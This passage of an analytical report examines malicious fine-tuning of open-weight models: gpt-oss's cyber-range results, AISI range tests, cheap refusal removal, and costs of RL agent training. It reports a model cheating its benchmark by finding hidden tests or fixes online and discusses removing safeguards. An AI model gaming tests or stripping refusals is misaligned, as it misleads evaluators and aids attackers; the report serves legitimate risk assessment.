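Wallace and colleagues also tested the model on five cyber ranges, four of which they rated easy and one medium. They expect that a security professional could solve all five. The medium range simulates an online shop, where the model has to move between several machines and exploit a series of weaknesses.

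Training appeared to raise the score on professional CTFs slightly, but the new score fell within the confidence interval of the old one. OpenAI puts the new score 3 percentage points below o3's. On the ranges, every model, including o3, scored 0% without hints. The two documents disagree about whether hints helped. Wallace and colleagues write that the models scored 0% unless they received hints, but the model card reports that no model solved any scenario even with a rough plan of the attack.

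None of the other methods the team tried added more than four percentage points. In one, they trained gpt-oss to imitate successful runs by a precursor to o3. In the password-lock experiments, a single good demonstration often brought back most of a hidden skill, so if gpt-oss had a strong hidden ability at CTFs, imitating a stronger model should have had a fair chance of revealing it. The failure suggests that the ability was missing, or that OpenAI's earlier training had already drawn out what was there. It isn't conclusive, because the demonstrations came from the easier challenges and the test used professional ones.

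Repeated attempts helped, but slowly. Wallace and colleagues fitted the model's success rate over *k* attempts with the formula

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)^(*k*^α)

Here *p* is the chance of success on one attempt, and α reflects how far retries repeat the same mistakes. If α is 1, every retry is independent, while if α is 0.5, a hundred attempts are worth only ten independent ones. OpenAI estimated from the fit that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to reach 75% on the professional set. An attacker searching public source code for flaws could perhaps tolerate that many failures, but someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live network probably couldn't.

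Most of the failures the team saw had little to do with cybersecurity. The model misunderstood time limits on its tools, waited for slow commands, made formatting errors when calling tools, abandoned promising approaches, and sometimes gave up and guessed. In 74% of cases it never tried to use the browser, and browsing turned up something helpful only 4% of the time. Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss had already been trained extensively as a general agent, so it wasn't surprising that some extra training in one field failed to improve it much.

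### Why the two results aren't a fair comparison

That explanation is plausible, but it doesn't settle whether long-horizon skill is inherently hard to add. The table lists the main differences between the two experiments.

| | Biology | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals before fine-tuning | Always on the long-form questions, rarely elsewhere | None |
| Help from the web | One of the two main sources of improvement | Very little |
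| Training material | Several question sets, expert data, protocols with errors | 264 CTF challenges |
| Final tests | Written or multiple-choice answers | Puzzles and simulated networks |

Removing refusals produced much of the gain in biology but couldn't improve the cybersecurity results, because the cybersecurity model had never refused a test. A fair comparison would start both experiments from a model that already complies, and would either leave out the browser or make it equally useful in both. The difference between the fields would then be smaller, though the published descriptions don't show by how much.

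OpenAI had also put much of its effort into agent skills before the experiment began, training the released model with RL on a broad range of tasks, including coding and tool use. The model therefore started with a great deal of the training that might raise long-horizon skill. The lack of improvement after a little more training of the same kind may mean that the easy gains had already been made. A model with less agent training might have improved much more, and such gains would be more likely to show on CTFs easier than the professional set.

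The training material was also narrow. Wallace and colleagues call their datasets relatively small and their coverage of skills incomplete. The datasets included many cryptography puzzles, for instance, but no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. None of the 264 challenges was a cyber range. The experiment therefore showed that practice on puzzles didn't carry over to network attacks for this model, but it didn't test the effect of training on networks.

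Fine-tuning could also have taken gpt-oss much further through an attack without raising its score above 0%, because the ranges counted only complete solutions. A model that completed one step would score the same as one that got stuck just before the end. o3 also scored 0%, even though it beat gpt-oss on the CTFs, so the ranges couldn't distinguish the two models. OpenAI made 30 attempts at each evaluation, and when 30 attempts at a task all fail, the true success rate could still be nearly 10%.

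The CTF score also obscures improvement, but for a different reason. It measures the chance that at least one of twelve attempts succeeds (pass@12). If a model solves a challenge in 25% of its attempts, its pass@12 is already about 97%, so tripling its reliability to 75% would raise pass@12 by only 3 points. Long tasks require this kind of reliability because errors compound over many steps.

It is unclear whether the models failed on the ranges because the scenarios were long. They also failed an easy scenario that, according to the model card, required little chaining of actions, and another that "does not require much reasoning or planning". They may have lacked a particular piece of security knowledge or been unable to identify which weakness mattered. Poor agent skills are the better guess, given the general failures that Wallace and colleagues describe, but a model can also give up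 early because it lacks the knowledge to try something else.

The biology tests included no long task, such as planning a research project and revising the plan after a series of disappointing results. The study therefore compares answering questions in biology with acting in cybersecurity, so it can't separate the effect of the field from the effect of the type of ability. Asking the fine-tuned cybersecurity model difficult security questions would have helped. If its answers had improved while its performance on the cyber ranges stayed flat, that would have been evidence that fine-tuning adds knowledge more easily than skill.

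In the cybersecurity experiment, a strong team using OpenAI's own training system trained gpt-oss, a good open-weight model of mid-2025, on CTFs, but the model still couldn't complete small cyber ranges. This is evidence against the idea that any expert group can quickly add whatever dangerous skill it wants. It also fits the idea that fine-tuning restores latent abilities more easily than it adds missing ones. The largest gain in biology came from removing a refusal that had hidden existing ability, whereas in cybersecurity there was no refusal to remove, and the model seems to have lacked the ability itself.

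### Why OpenAI left out self-improvement

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for tracking severe risks, covers a third category, AI self-improvement. A model reaches the "High" level in this category if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, relative to how they worked in 2024. That work would include long programming and research tasks, so this category is the purest test of long-horizon skill of the three.

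Wallace and colleagues didn't fine-tune gpt-oss for AI self-improvement because the model was not close to the High level and they thought incremental fine-tuning was unlikely to raise these abilities substantially. The main training of gpt-oss had already included many software and research tasks, so they expected a small gap between its demonstrated and actual abilities. They did run the released model and the version without refusals on OpenAI's self-improvement tests, and both fell clearly short of High.

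The test scores make their expectation reasonable. OpenAI reports that gpt-oss performed about as well as o3 and o4-mini on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix real software problems. It was also within two points of o4-mini at reproducing changes that OpenAI's staff had made to the company's code. Since gpt-oss performed so similarly to these closed models, it probably didn't have much hidden ability.

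But the claim that fine-tuning wouldn't help was a reason for not running the experiment, so it shouldn't be cited as a finding. The flat cybersecurity result gives the claim some support, but only indirectly, for the reasons above. The team also had far more relevant training material for software engineering than for cybersecurity, and OpenAI could have built many more coding environments with automatic checks. It is unknown whether a large training run on those environments would have enabled gpt-oss to finish longer tasks.

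### Long ranges that general models have since completed

The models that scored zero on OpenAI's ranges are now an older generation. AISI built a range called The Last Ones, a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines where an attack takes 32 steps. It estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the attack. Unlike OpenAI's test, AISI's gives partial credit by counting the steps a model completes.

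In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported the first complete solution of The Last Ones, by Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which finished the range in 3 of 10 attempts. The model also solved 73% of expert-level CTFs, none of which any model could solve before April 2025. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint (saved version) of the model completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. It also completed Cooling Tower, an industrial control system range that no model had solved before, in 3 of 10.

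AISI points out that a notable jump in capability doesn't always require a new model release. The rise from 3 to 6 completions between the two checkpoints could easily be luck with so few attempts, but the first solutions of Cooling Tower make a real improvement more likely. AISI doesn't describe what Anthropic changed. If the change was further training, it shows that a developer can add long-horizon skill this way with its own resources, but not that an outsider could.

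These ranges are still easier than many real targets. They have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm, and the attacker starts inside the network.

Models have also improved in biology. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* finds that they now outperform PhD-level experts at writing protocols and at laboratory troubleshooting, the task on which gpt-oss fell short even after targeted training. AISI used its own tests, so its result doesn't show that today's models would pass OpenAI's, but it is no longer safe to assume that leading models are worse than experts at troubleshooting. In both fields, later general models gained the abilities that OpenAI's team had failed to add to gpt-oss.

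### How far open-weight models trail

The models that first completed the ranges were closed. An attacker who wants to fine-tune a model depends on what developers have released, so the delay between closed and open-weight models matters. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated this delay at 4 to 7 months for cybersecurity, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

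The delay depended on the kind of task. On short, self-contained tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On the ranges, it matched only Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older than GLM-5.2. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched a model five months older on the short tasks but did worse than one seven months older on The Last Ones.

This looks like another case of long-horizon skill lagging behind shorter abilities. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, suggests that open-weight models can look strong but generalise less well than closed models. Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, which sells closed models, and he offers this as an impression. AISI is more cautious and treats the wider gap as weaker evidence because it has few ranges. It also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks the security skill for a particular step or the agent skill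 to keep a long plan going. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stopped, which fits either explanation.

AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), then jointly tested a stronger open-weight model, Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It completed The Last Ones in 1 of 10 attempts (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). Moonshot later released the weights (TechInformed, *open weight ai model kimi k3 completes simulated network attack*).

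The table shows results on this one range, with the same limit of 100 million tokens on each attempt.

| Model | Weights | Average step reached, out of 32 | Complete solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Closed | 16 | None |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April test | Closed | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | 11 | None reported |
| Kimi K3 | Open | 17 | 1 of 10 |
| Leading US models at the time of the Kimi K3 test | Closed | 28.5 | 6 and 7 of 10 |

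Kimi K3's average progress resembles that of Opus 4.6, which came out about five months earlier. Measured by the date of the first complete solution, the delay was only about three months, but one success in ten is weak evidence of a reliable ability, because the true rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. Kimi K3 also failed at a harder kind of task, writing exploits for the software that runs web pages in Chrome. It never gained full control of the target in 41 tasks, while the strongest models did so in 20 on average.

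In August 2025, OpenAI's specialists couldn't get a fine-tuned gpt-oss through a single small cyber range. Less than a year later, an open-weight model completed a 20-hour range once, without any malicious fine-tuning. OpenAI and AISI used different ranges, so the results don't show how much models improved. But they suggest that an attacker who wanted this skill would have done better waiting for newer models than spending a seven-figure sum on gpt-oss.

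Waiting also requires almost no expertise. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks in the joint test. AISI found that DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused a task but complied after being asked again a few times. AISI estimates that a full attempt at the range cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro.

### Repeating the test on a 2026 model

AISI tested open-weight models roughly as their developers released them. It didn't use specialised methods to draw out more ability, so it warns that its results probably slightly underestimate what the models can do. The gpt-oss study can't show how large the underestimate is for much stronger models.

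Thinking Machines, an American AI company, repeated part of OpenAI's work on its own open-weight model, Inkling, which it released on 15 July (*Inkling Model Card*, 2026). The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes how it fine-tuned Inkling and a smaller version to comply with harmful requests, then tested both on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear topics and on cybersecurity. It found that they gave attackers no help beyond what existing open-weight models already offered.

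Thinking Machines repeated only the refusal-removal part of OpenAI's experiment. It doesn't describe training Inkling to become better at biology or at attacking networks, and it gives no scores. Its result supports the view that removing refusals doesn't create ability, but it doesn't settle whether an expert team could add the missing skill, which is the harder part of OpenAI's question.

Refusal removal seems to have become cheap even for large models. Nexairi Mentis' *What is model distillation and why does it matter for AI safety?* reports that Yong and colleagues (2026) spent about $500 fine-tuning Kimi K2.5, an earlier model in the same family as K3, and cut its refusals on a standard set of harmful requests from 100% to 5%. This is a second-hand account, and a refusal rate doesn't measure how good the answers were. But $500 is far less than the budget OpenAI assumed.

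Both companies based their conclusions partly on a comparison with models that anyone could already download. This comparison is a sensible way to judge a single release, but it can miss the combined effect of many. Wallace and colleagues warned that a series of releases, each only slightly more capable than the last, could bring open-weight models to a dangerous level. They also expected that even small open-weight models might reach the High level if progress continued.

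*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* accepts that assessing the worst case for an open-weight model requires malicious fine-tuning, but says researchers still don't know how to estimate that worst case rigorously. A fuller repeat of OpenAI's experiment could now start with a more capable model. With gpt-oss, RL on a cyber range would have had no complete solutions to reward, whereas Kimi K3 occasionally produces one and gets halfway on average. Evaluators could remove Kimi K3's refusals, train it on some ranges, and compare the average step it reaches on the others before and after training. A rise from step 17 towards 28.5 on those unseen ranges would show that fine-tuning can add long-horizon skill to a model that already has some. If the average stayed near 17, it would be much harder to attribute the flat result for gpt-oss to a weak model or an insensitive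 test.

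## What it takes to train an agent for longer tasks

OpenAI's specialists barely improved gpt-oss at professional hacking puzzles, but in another 2025 experiment, researchers raised an older model's score on high-school puzzles by more than 40% for less than $36. These results are compatible because the high-school puzzles were short and most of the gain came from letting the model try again. Training an agent for longer work, such as repairing software, takes thousands of environments and either a large set of demonstrations or tens of thousands of practice attempts.

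### A 40% gain for under $36

*Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) tested how far an attacker with very little computing power could improve a hacking agent. The attacker had 8 GPU-hours on Nvidia H100 chips and no outside data, experts or stronger models. The agent ran on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open-weight programming model with 32 billion parameters. It worked on CTF challenges from a competition for high-school students, 54 for practice and 36 for the test.

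The unmodified agent solved 58% of the test challenges at the first attempt. The best use of the budget raised this by more than 40%, to above 81%. But the new score counts a challenge as solved if any of several attempts succeeds, so the two scores aren't directly comparable. If all the challenges were equally hard and the attempts were independent, a second attempt alone would raise 58% to 82%. In practice a second attempt helps less, because an agent tends to repeat its mistakes.

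Eight GPU-hours were enough for up to 33 attempts at each challenge. Having the model revise its own instructions after each failure worked even better, although the same compute allowed only 15 rounds. Neither method changed the weights, so most of the gain came from using an unchanged model persistently.

Wei and colleagues also tried fine-tuning. The agent attempted each of the 54 practice challenges once and solved 33. Training the model on the records of those 33 successes improved its performance on unseen test challenges of the same kind, whether it had one attempt or several. But collecting the successes, training on them and testing the result used 7.1 of the 8 GPU-hours in the budget. Longer training also made the model's answers less varied, so extra attempts helped it less.

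These were very short tasks. The 33 records contained 181 model responses, an average of between five and six per solved challenge. The model had also produced all the successes itself, so the training data contained nothing it had never done. The training probably made the model more reliable at something it could already do, much as a few demonstrations brought back suppressed tool use.

### When an agent can start again

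Retrying only helps if the agent can go back to the beginning. Wei and colleagues distinguish environments that can be reset from those in which actions have lasting effects. An agent editing a copy of a spreadsheet can start again with a new copy, but one that has emailed the wrong price to every customer can't undo it. In security, an attacker can restart a puzzle on their own computer as often as they like, whereas a live system may lock an account after several failed logins.

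Suppose an attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and each failure ends the whole effort with probability *d*, for example because somebody notices. If the agent otherwise keeps trying, then

P(eventual success) = *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*d*)

An agent that succeeds in only 5% of attempts is sure to succeed eventually if it can try again after every failure (*d* = 0). With the same skill, its chance of ever succeeding drops to about 34% if one failure in ten ends the effort, and to less than 10% if half of failures do.

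The agent must also be able to tell which attempt worked. In CTFs, finding the hidden string confirms success. Many break-ins also give a clear sign of success, and Wei and colleagues think this makes cybersecurity unusually well suited to self-improving agents. Having 33 different laboratory protocols helps much less if there is no way to tell which one is right.

When an agent gets only one attempt at a task, the attacker has to raise the success rate of that attempt. The attacker can do this by fine-tuning the agent, reorganising its workflow or letting the attempt run longer. But fine-tuning and reorganising the workflow require practice tasks and computing power in advance, and letting attempts run longer stopped helping at 40 rounds of interaction. The success rate therefore improved less within 8 GPU-hours than it did for tasks that can be restarted.

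Most dangerous projects probably lie between these extremes. A laboratory can repeat a failed experiment, but each repeat may take days and use up materials. The $36 result is best read as a warning about puzzles and other work that an attacker can do privately on a computer. It is weak evidence about operations where failure has consequences.

RL also needs tasks that can be restarted, because the model has to attempt each one many times from the same starting point. Software repair suits this because a trainer can restore the faulty program and rerun its tests. That makes it a good harmless field for studying what training for longer tasks requires.

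### What the environments and demonstrations cost

In a typical software-repair task, the agent reads a bug report, searches the program for the cause, edits the code and runs tests. The environment consists of a snapshot of the project with the bug still in it, everything needed to run the project, and tests that fail before the correct fix and pass after it.

Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026) published 45,320 such environments, called OpenSWE, in *daVinci-Env*. They started from about 572,000 code changes proposed on GitHub and had AI agents rebuild each project and write a script to run its tests. About 8% of the changes became working environments. Construction took two weeks on 64 machines and cost $891,000, or roughly $20 per environment.

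They then had an existing model, GLM-4.7, attempt each task four times. They kept successful attempts only from tasks the model had solved once or twice, which excluded tasks that were too easy or seemingly impossible. This left about 13,000 demonstrations from roughly 9,000 environments. Producing them cost another $576,000, or about $44 per demonstration.

Fu and colleagues trained two models to imitate these demonstrations, without any RL. They tested the models on SWE-bench Verified, the set of real software repairs on which gpt-oss had come close to o3. The 32-billion-parameter model solved 62.4% and the 72-billion-parameter model solved 66.0%. Scores rose by about the same amount each time the training doubled and were still rising at the end, whereas the theorem prover's suppressed tool use had levelled off after 100 recorded sessions. We would expect this difference if the prover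 was recovering an old skill and the software models were building one, although the tests are too different for a strict comparison.

Someone starting today could use existing public demonstrations instead of spending $1.47 million. When the same team trained the larger model on demonstrations from SWE-rebench, an older public collection, it scored 63.4%, only 2.6 points lower. The smaller model dropped further, from 62.4% to 50.2%.

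The training also left factual recall almost unchanged. The 32-billion-parameter model's score stayed at 83.6% on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, and rose from 59.1% to 60.5% on a trivia test. Its scores rose more on short programming problems, from 61.4% to 90.5%, and on mathematics problems, from 58.0% to 66.2%. So training can raise skill a good deal without adding many facts, the reverse of what relearning does. Part of the programming gain may be superficial, because Fu and colleagues started from raw pretrained models, which may not have learned to present answers in the expected form.

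### What RL on software repair costs

RL replaces most of the demonstrations with practice. In *Arctic-SWE*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-4B, a small open-weight model, on 3,606 public software tasks using one machine with eight Nvidia B200 chips. The model's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 47.4% to 62.0%. They later trained the same model again, and a larger one, on 7,500 more carefully checked tasks from three public collections.

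| Starting model | Training | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | RL on 3,606 tasks | 47.4% | 62.0% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | RL on 7,500 checked tasks | 47.4% | 65.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | RL on 7,500 checked tasks | 56.2% | 65.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, pretrained only | About 13,000 demonstrations | – | 62.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, pretrained only | About 13,000 demonstrations | – | 66.0% |

Fu and colleagues trained the models in the last two rows. The two teams used different scaffolding and slightly different versions of the test, so small differences between their results mean little.

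The 62.0% score came after 340 updates of the weights. In the run that Liu and colleagues timed, an update took about 22 minutes at first and 12 minutes after they improved how the machine divided the work. At those speeds, 340 updates would take roughly 530 to 1,000 GPU-hours. Assuming a B200 rents for $5 an hour, the training would cost $2,600 to $5,000, not counting earlier failed experiments. That is far more than the roughly $100 it costs to fine-tune a filtered model on missing facts, but many private individuals could afford it.

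Training also takes many attempts. In the run on 7,500 tasks, each update used eight attempts at each of 16 tasks. The small model did best after 250 updates, or about 32,000 attempts, each of up to 100 turns. Larger models need more hardware. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes RL training of a 14-billion-parameter software agent on 64 Nvidia A100 chips, with up to 512 environments running at once.

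The improvement extended beyond the kind of task used in training. All 7,500 training tasks used Python, but on a harder test covering several programming languages, the small model gained about as much overall (21.8 points) as on the Python part (21.5 points). RL can therefore teach something about repairing software in general. These results don't show whether the improvement would carry over to another field, and practice on puzzles did not enable gpt-oss to get through a simulated network.

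These results are good evidence that outsiders can improve an agent's performance on many-step tasks. But the small model was already fixing nearly half the bugs on its first attempt, so Liu and colleagues were extending an ability that its developer had built. Each task was also a single repair. Training on projects that take a person a week would mean longer attempts, fewer of them for the same money, and probably fewer successes to learn from.

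More training can also lower an agent's performance. The small model's score fell by 8.6 points over the 200 updates after its peak. It was forgetting tasks it had mastered, and its average reward on a sample of these fell from 0.95 to 0.85 between updates 350 and 500. The 9-billion-parameter model showed almost no such forgetting when Liu and colleagues trained it on the same tasks with the same settings. An attacker can keep the best saved copy, but an evaluator who tests only the last one may underestimate what the training achieved.

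### Why demonstrations usually come first

OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, a guide for customers, warns that RL can't improve a model at a task where its success rate is 0%.

A success rate just above zero is nearly as bad as zero. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at each set of accounts, and each attempt takes fifty steps. At 90% accuracy per step, only about 4% of these groups of eight will contain a success, and the model learns nothing from the rest. If demonstrations first raise its accuracy to 95%, 47% of the groups will contain one. The model still fails most attempts, but during RL it can now learn from roughly twelve times as many groups.

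Fang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *NINJA*, used demonstrations and then RL to train an open-weight model to find the part of a program responsible for a bug. They had Claude Haiku 4.5, a closed model from Anthropic, produce the demonstrations, discarded the incorrect ones, and trained the open-weight model to imitate the rest. This taught it to use the search tools properly and explore a program sensibly. After RL, the model was better at the task than Claude Haiku 4.5. *SWE-TRACE* (2026) also puts demonstrations before RL.

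RL may add only a little after good demonstrations. In Fu and colleagues' comparison of published models, SWE-Master scored 57.8% on SWE-bench Verified after imitation training and 61.4% after further training with RL. Liu and colleagues needed no demonstrations of their own because their model already succeeded often enough for RL to work.

A skill that no available model has is hard to train, because there are no demonstrations to imitate and reinforcement learning (RL) rarely produces a success to reward. Easier versions of the task or partial credit could help, but someone would have to design them. The problem also shrinks whenever a stronger model is released, because its successful attempts can serve as demonstrations for weaker models.

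### One reward for a hundred actions

A success after a hundred actions doesn't show which of them mattered. In a common form of RL, the model attempts a task several times, and each attempt gets a score based on how it compares with the others:

advantage of attempt *i* = reward of attempt *i* − average reward of the group

In the simplest version, training then makes every action in an attempt more or less likely according to one number, the attempt's reward minus the average reward. Suppose a model does a firm's accounts eight times and gets them right twice. With a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, the average is 0.25. Every action in the two successes gets +0.75, including a wrong entry that the model later corrected, and every action in the six failures gets −0.25, including perhaps 49 correct steps before one mistake.

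These errors average out over enough attempts, but the number needed can be large. If one early decision raises the chance of finishing from 20% to 80%, about four attempts with it and four without are enough to distinguish the difference from noise (twice its standard error). But many decisions in long tasks have much smaller effects, and if one raises the chance only from 20% to 25%, it takes about 550 attempts with it and 550 without.

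When an agent writes an invalid command, the software running it often returns a hint and lets it continue. Liu and colleagues found that a public RL recipe that allowed this did well at first and then collapsed. When an attempt succeeded, training rewarded its invalid commands along with everything else. They fixed the problem by ending an attempt, with no reward, as soon as the model produced an invalid command.

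Other researchers try to give credit at a finer scale. *SWE-MILE* (2026) rewards milestones on the way to a repair, and *SWE-TRACE* has a model score the process against a rubric. Fang and colleagues split the work between a navigator that chooses which files to inspect and inspectors that read them. Each inspector is scored only on the files it visited, so the navigator's mistakes don't count against it.

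Finer credit isn't always necessary, since Liu and colleagues reached 62.0% with little more than a reward at the end. It should matter more as tasks get longer, but it requires someone who knows which milestones are useful. That is easier to know in software than in a field where few people have ever completed the task.

### Tests that reward wrong repairs

Even the reward at the end of a task can be wrong. Liu and colleagues checked 17,861 public software tasks that had passed the usual validation. On 5,351 of them, a plausible but wrong repair earned the full reward. On another 1,233, the tests required something that wasn't in the bug report, so a model could fail after doing what it was asked.

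Better tests clearly improved the trained model. Liu and colleagues strengthened the tests for 4,889 of the tasks with loose checks, then trained one model on the original tests and another on the stronger ones. The model trained on the stronger tests appeared to master fewer of its training tasks (29.0% against 40.9% after 250 updates) because false successes no longer counted. But it scored 59.1% on SWE-bench Verified after 200 updates, while the model trained on the original tests got no higher than 55.5%, even after 350.

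An agent can also cheat on the final test. In 19 of 60 trials with the usual setup, a larger model, Qwen3.8-27B, found the official fix or the hidden tests, for instance by looking through the project's saved history or going online. This raised its apparent success rate from 50% to 65%. Liu and colleagues removed the history and blocked network access for their own results.

All this was in software, where programmers had already written the tests for other reasons. For a dangerous project, someone would have to build the checks from scratch and have enough expertise to notice which ones pass work they should fail. The price of about $20 per environment is therefore close to a best case.

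### What outsiders can obtain in late 2026

Environments for software repair are plentiful. OpenSWE has 45,320, and Fu and colleagues also list about 32,700 in SWE-rebench V2, 21,300 in the original SWE-rebench and 20,200 released by Scale-SWE's developers. *SWE-MILE* cites SWE-Universe as evidence that automatic construction can produce a million environments. By contrast, OpenAI's team had only 264 challenges for its cybersecurity training.

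Recorded sessions are also easy to find, but most are short. Shi, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Agentic Capabilities via Grounded Interaction Synthesis*, examined several open collections of tool-use sessions. In more than 90% of the sessions, the longest chain of dependent tool calls had a length of at most two. Most of the tools only looked things up. Their own public collection is more demanding but still averages only 5.5 tool calls per session. Someone who wants recordings of long tasks outside programming will probably have to make them.

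Computing power for RL has become easier to rent, mainly for open-weight models. Thinking Machines' *Tinker* announcement opened the company's training service to everyone, on 12 December 2025 according to SiliconANGLE (2025). The models on offer include Kimi K2 Thinking, a trillion-parameter model from the same family as the Kimi K3 that completed a 20-hour cyber range. Customers can also fine-tune the company's own model, Inkling, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026). Tinker supports both supervised fine-tuning and RL, and it manages the hardware while customers supply their own data and algorithms (Vercel, *Thinking Machines models*).

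OpenAI, by contrast, is phasing out fine-tuning. Its guide lists only one model for RL fine-tuning, o4-mini from April 2025. According to its *Deprecations* page, OpenAI closed fine-tuning to new organisations on 7 May 2026 and will accept the last new jobs from existing customers on 6 January 2027. It also scheduled o4-mini for shutdown on 23 October 2026. Unless that plan changed, OpenAI's customers can no longer fine-tune any of its models with RL.

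In April, Microsoft still offered RL fine-tuning of o4-mini through its own cloud service (Microsoft, 2026), but it is unclear whether that continues after OpenAI's shutdown. Tessl, a software company, reports that customers can still fine-tune Google's Gemini through Vertex AI and Anthropic's Claude through Amazon Bedrock. Tessl doesn't mention RL for either, so these services may offer only supervised fine-tuning.

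The shift towards open-weight models makes screening training data a weaker safeguard. OpenAI screens customers' data automatically before a training job starts, and any hosted service could do the same. But a customer whose data is rejected can download an open-weight model and train it elsewhere. One machine with eight chips is enough to train a small model.

Expertise is still an obstacle, though a shrinking one. Liu and colleagues tried two public RL recipes on 160 tasks that their model could already solve at least occasionally. With both recipes, the success rate reached about 70% before training became unstable. In FrogNano, a rival project, RL on existing tasks brought the same small model to only 48% to 53% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 62.0% for Liu's team. The two teams used different tasks and scaffolding, but much of the gap may come from how they ran the training. An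 evaluator using the weaker recipe would have concluded that the model had little room to improve. Liu's team has now described its recipe in detail, so other groups can start from it.

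## Why existing abilities return quickly and missing ones do not

Researchers have mostly compared hazardous facts that a model still held with hazardous skills it never had, which may explain why the facts seem to return faster. The results for missing facts and hidden skills suggest that how quickly fine-tuning produces an ability depends more on whether the weights already hold it than on whether it is knowledge or skill. Long tasks still seem harder to add than facts, possibly because of their length.

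### The four cases side by side

| | Latent | Missing |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Fast. Ten harmless passages brought back most of the biology accuracy that unlearning had hidden. | Slower. Filtered models still resisted after 10,000 steps of training on the missing subject. |
| Skill | Fast for short skills. One demonstration was often enough for writing programs, and 100 recorded sessions for calling tools. There is no result for tasks that take hours. | Slow, or no clear change. Software repair took about 13,000 demonstrations or 32,000 practice attempts, and practice on puzzles didn't get gpt-oss through a cyber range. |

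Comparing cells within a row holds the type of ability roughly constant. For knowledge, O'Brien and colleagues made the cleanest comparison, because their models differed almost only in whether the training data had contained the facts. The results in the skill row show the same pattern, but they are weaker evidence because they come from different models doing different tasks.

Within a column, latent skills returned no more slowly than latent knowledge, but missing skills cost more to teach than missing knowledge. Teaching a filtered model its missing subject takes less than $100 of computing, while improving a model that could already do some software repair took thousands of dollars. Teaching an entirely missing skill would probably cost more.

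On this evidence, the contrast comes mostly from whether an ability is latent or missing. The size of that difference is uncertain, since Rathi and Radford found that one kind of filtered model needed only 1.5 times as much fine-tuning text as an unlearned one. The grid also lacks a result for latent skill at long tasks. If such a skill returned slowly, the type of ability (knowledge or long-horizon skill) would explain more of the contrast than it now seems to.

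### How much training has to add

A latent ability may return quickly because training has little to add. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose a way to measure this in bits. Before the model trains on each example, the experimenter records how poorly it predicts the right answer. This loss is −log₂ of the probability that the model gives to that answer, so a probability of one eighth means a loss of 3 bits. Excess description length (EDL) is the sum of these losses minus the loss that the finished model would have on the same number of new examples:

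EDL = Σ ℓ(θᵢ₋₁; xᵢ, yᵢ) − *n* × *L*test(θ*)

Here ℓ is the loss on example *i*, with input *xᵢ* and correct answer *yᵢ*, for a model that has trained only on the examples before it. There are *n* examples, and *L*test(θ*) is the finished model's average loss on new examples. The subtraction removes whatever the model still can't predict after training. If the answers are coin flips, the model's loss is about one bit per new answer both before and after training, and the EDL is about zero however long training lasts.

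In one toy model, a single example settles which of several rules applies. Take the model that can write Portuguese but replies only in English. Suppose it could reply in any of eight languages and the start of training leaves all eight equally likely. Encoding the first Portuguese reply takes 3 bits, counting only the choice of language, and encoding each later reply takes none. The EDL is therefore 3 bits whether training uses ten examples or ten thousand.

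A model that has never seen Portuguese has to learn the words too. If there are 1,000 equally common words and each example contains one at random, it takes about 7,500 examples on average to see every word at least once, because later examples mostly repeat words the model has already seen. Donoway and colleagues use this kind of calculation to explain why the gain per example can rise for a while when training teaches something new. They expect it to fall from the start when training brings out an existing ability.

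In the single-example result, an answer can't carry more information on average about which rule applies than its own entropy (average unpredictability). The formal result includes this cap, but the paper partly obscures it by saying that a low-entropy answer can still carry a great deal of information about the rule. A letter chosen from four options carries at most 2 bits on average, while a whole program can carry far more. This fits the suggestion by Greenblatt and colleagues that longer answers made hidden programming skill easier to unlock than multiple-choice answers.

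Experiments on real models support the basic idea. *Bits That Count* reports that bringing out an existing ability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching a new one to a similar level. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, training 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights closed up to half the gap between the original model and a fully fine-tuned one. At 32 bits each, 100 weights can store at most 400 bytes, about as much as a short paragraph, so most of what the models gained must already have been in the other weights.

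The most useful test changed whether an ability was latent while keeping its type the same. Donoway and colleagues report that when they first taught a model a component skill, such as multiplication, a task that had required teaching then required only elicitation. This also cut the information thresholds they measured by a factor of roughly 10 to 100. Because the experimenters had taught the model the skill, we can call it latent without relying on how fast it came back.

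A low EDL doesn't prove that an ability was latent, because some missing information takes only a few bits to add. A bakery's new closing time, for example, is missing from every model's weights. This may help explain why restoring a filtered subject is slow but still takes few resources. The framework covers only supervised fine-tuning, and Donoway and colleagues leave extending it to RL for later work.

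### Reweighting what a model can already do

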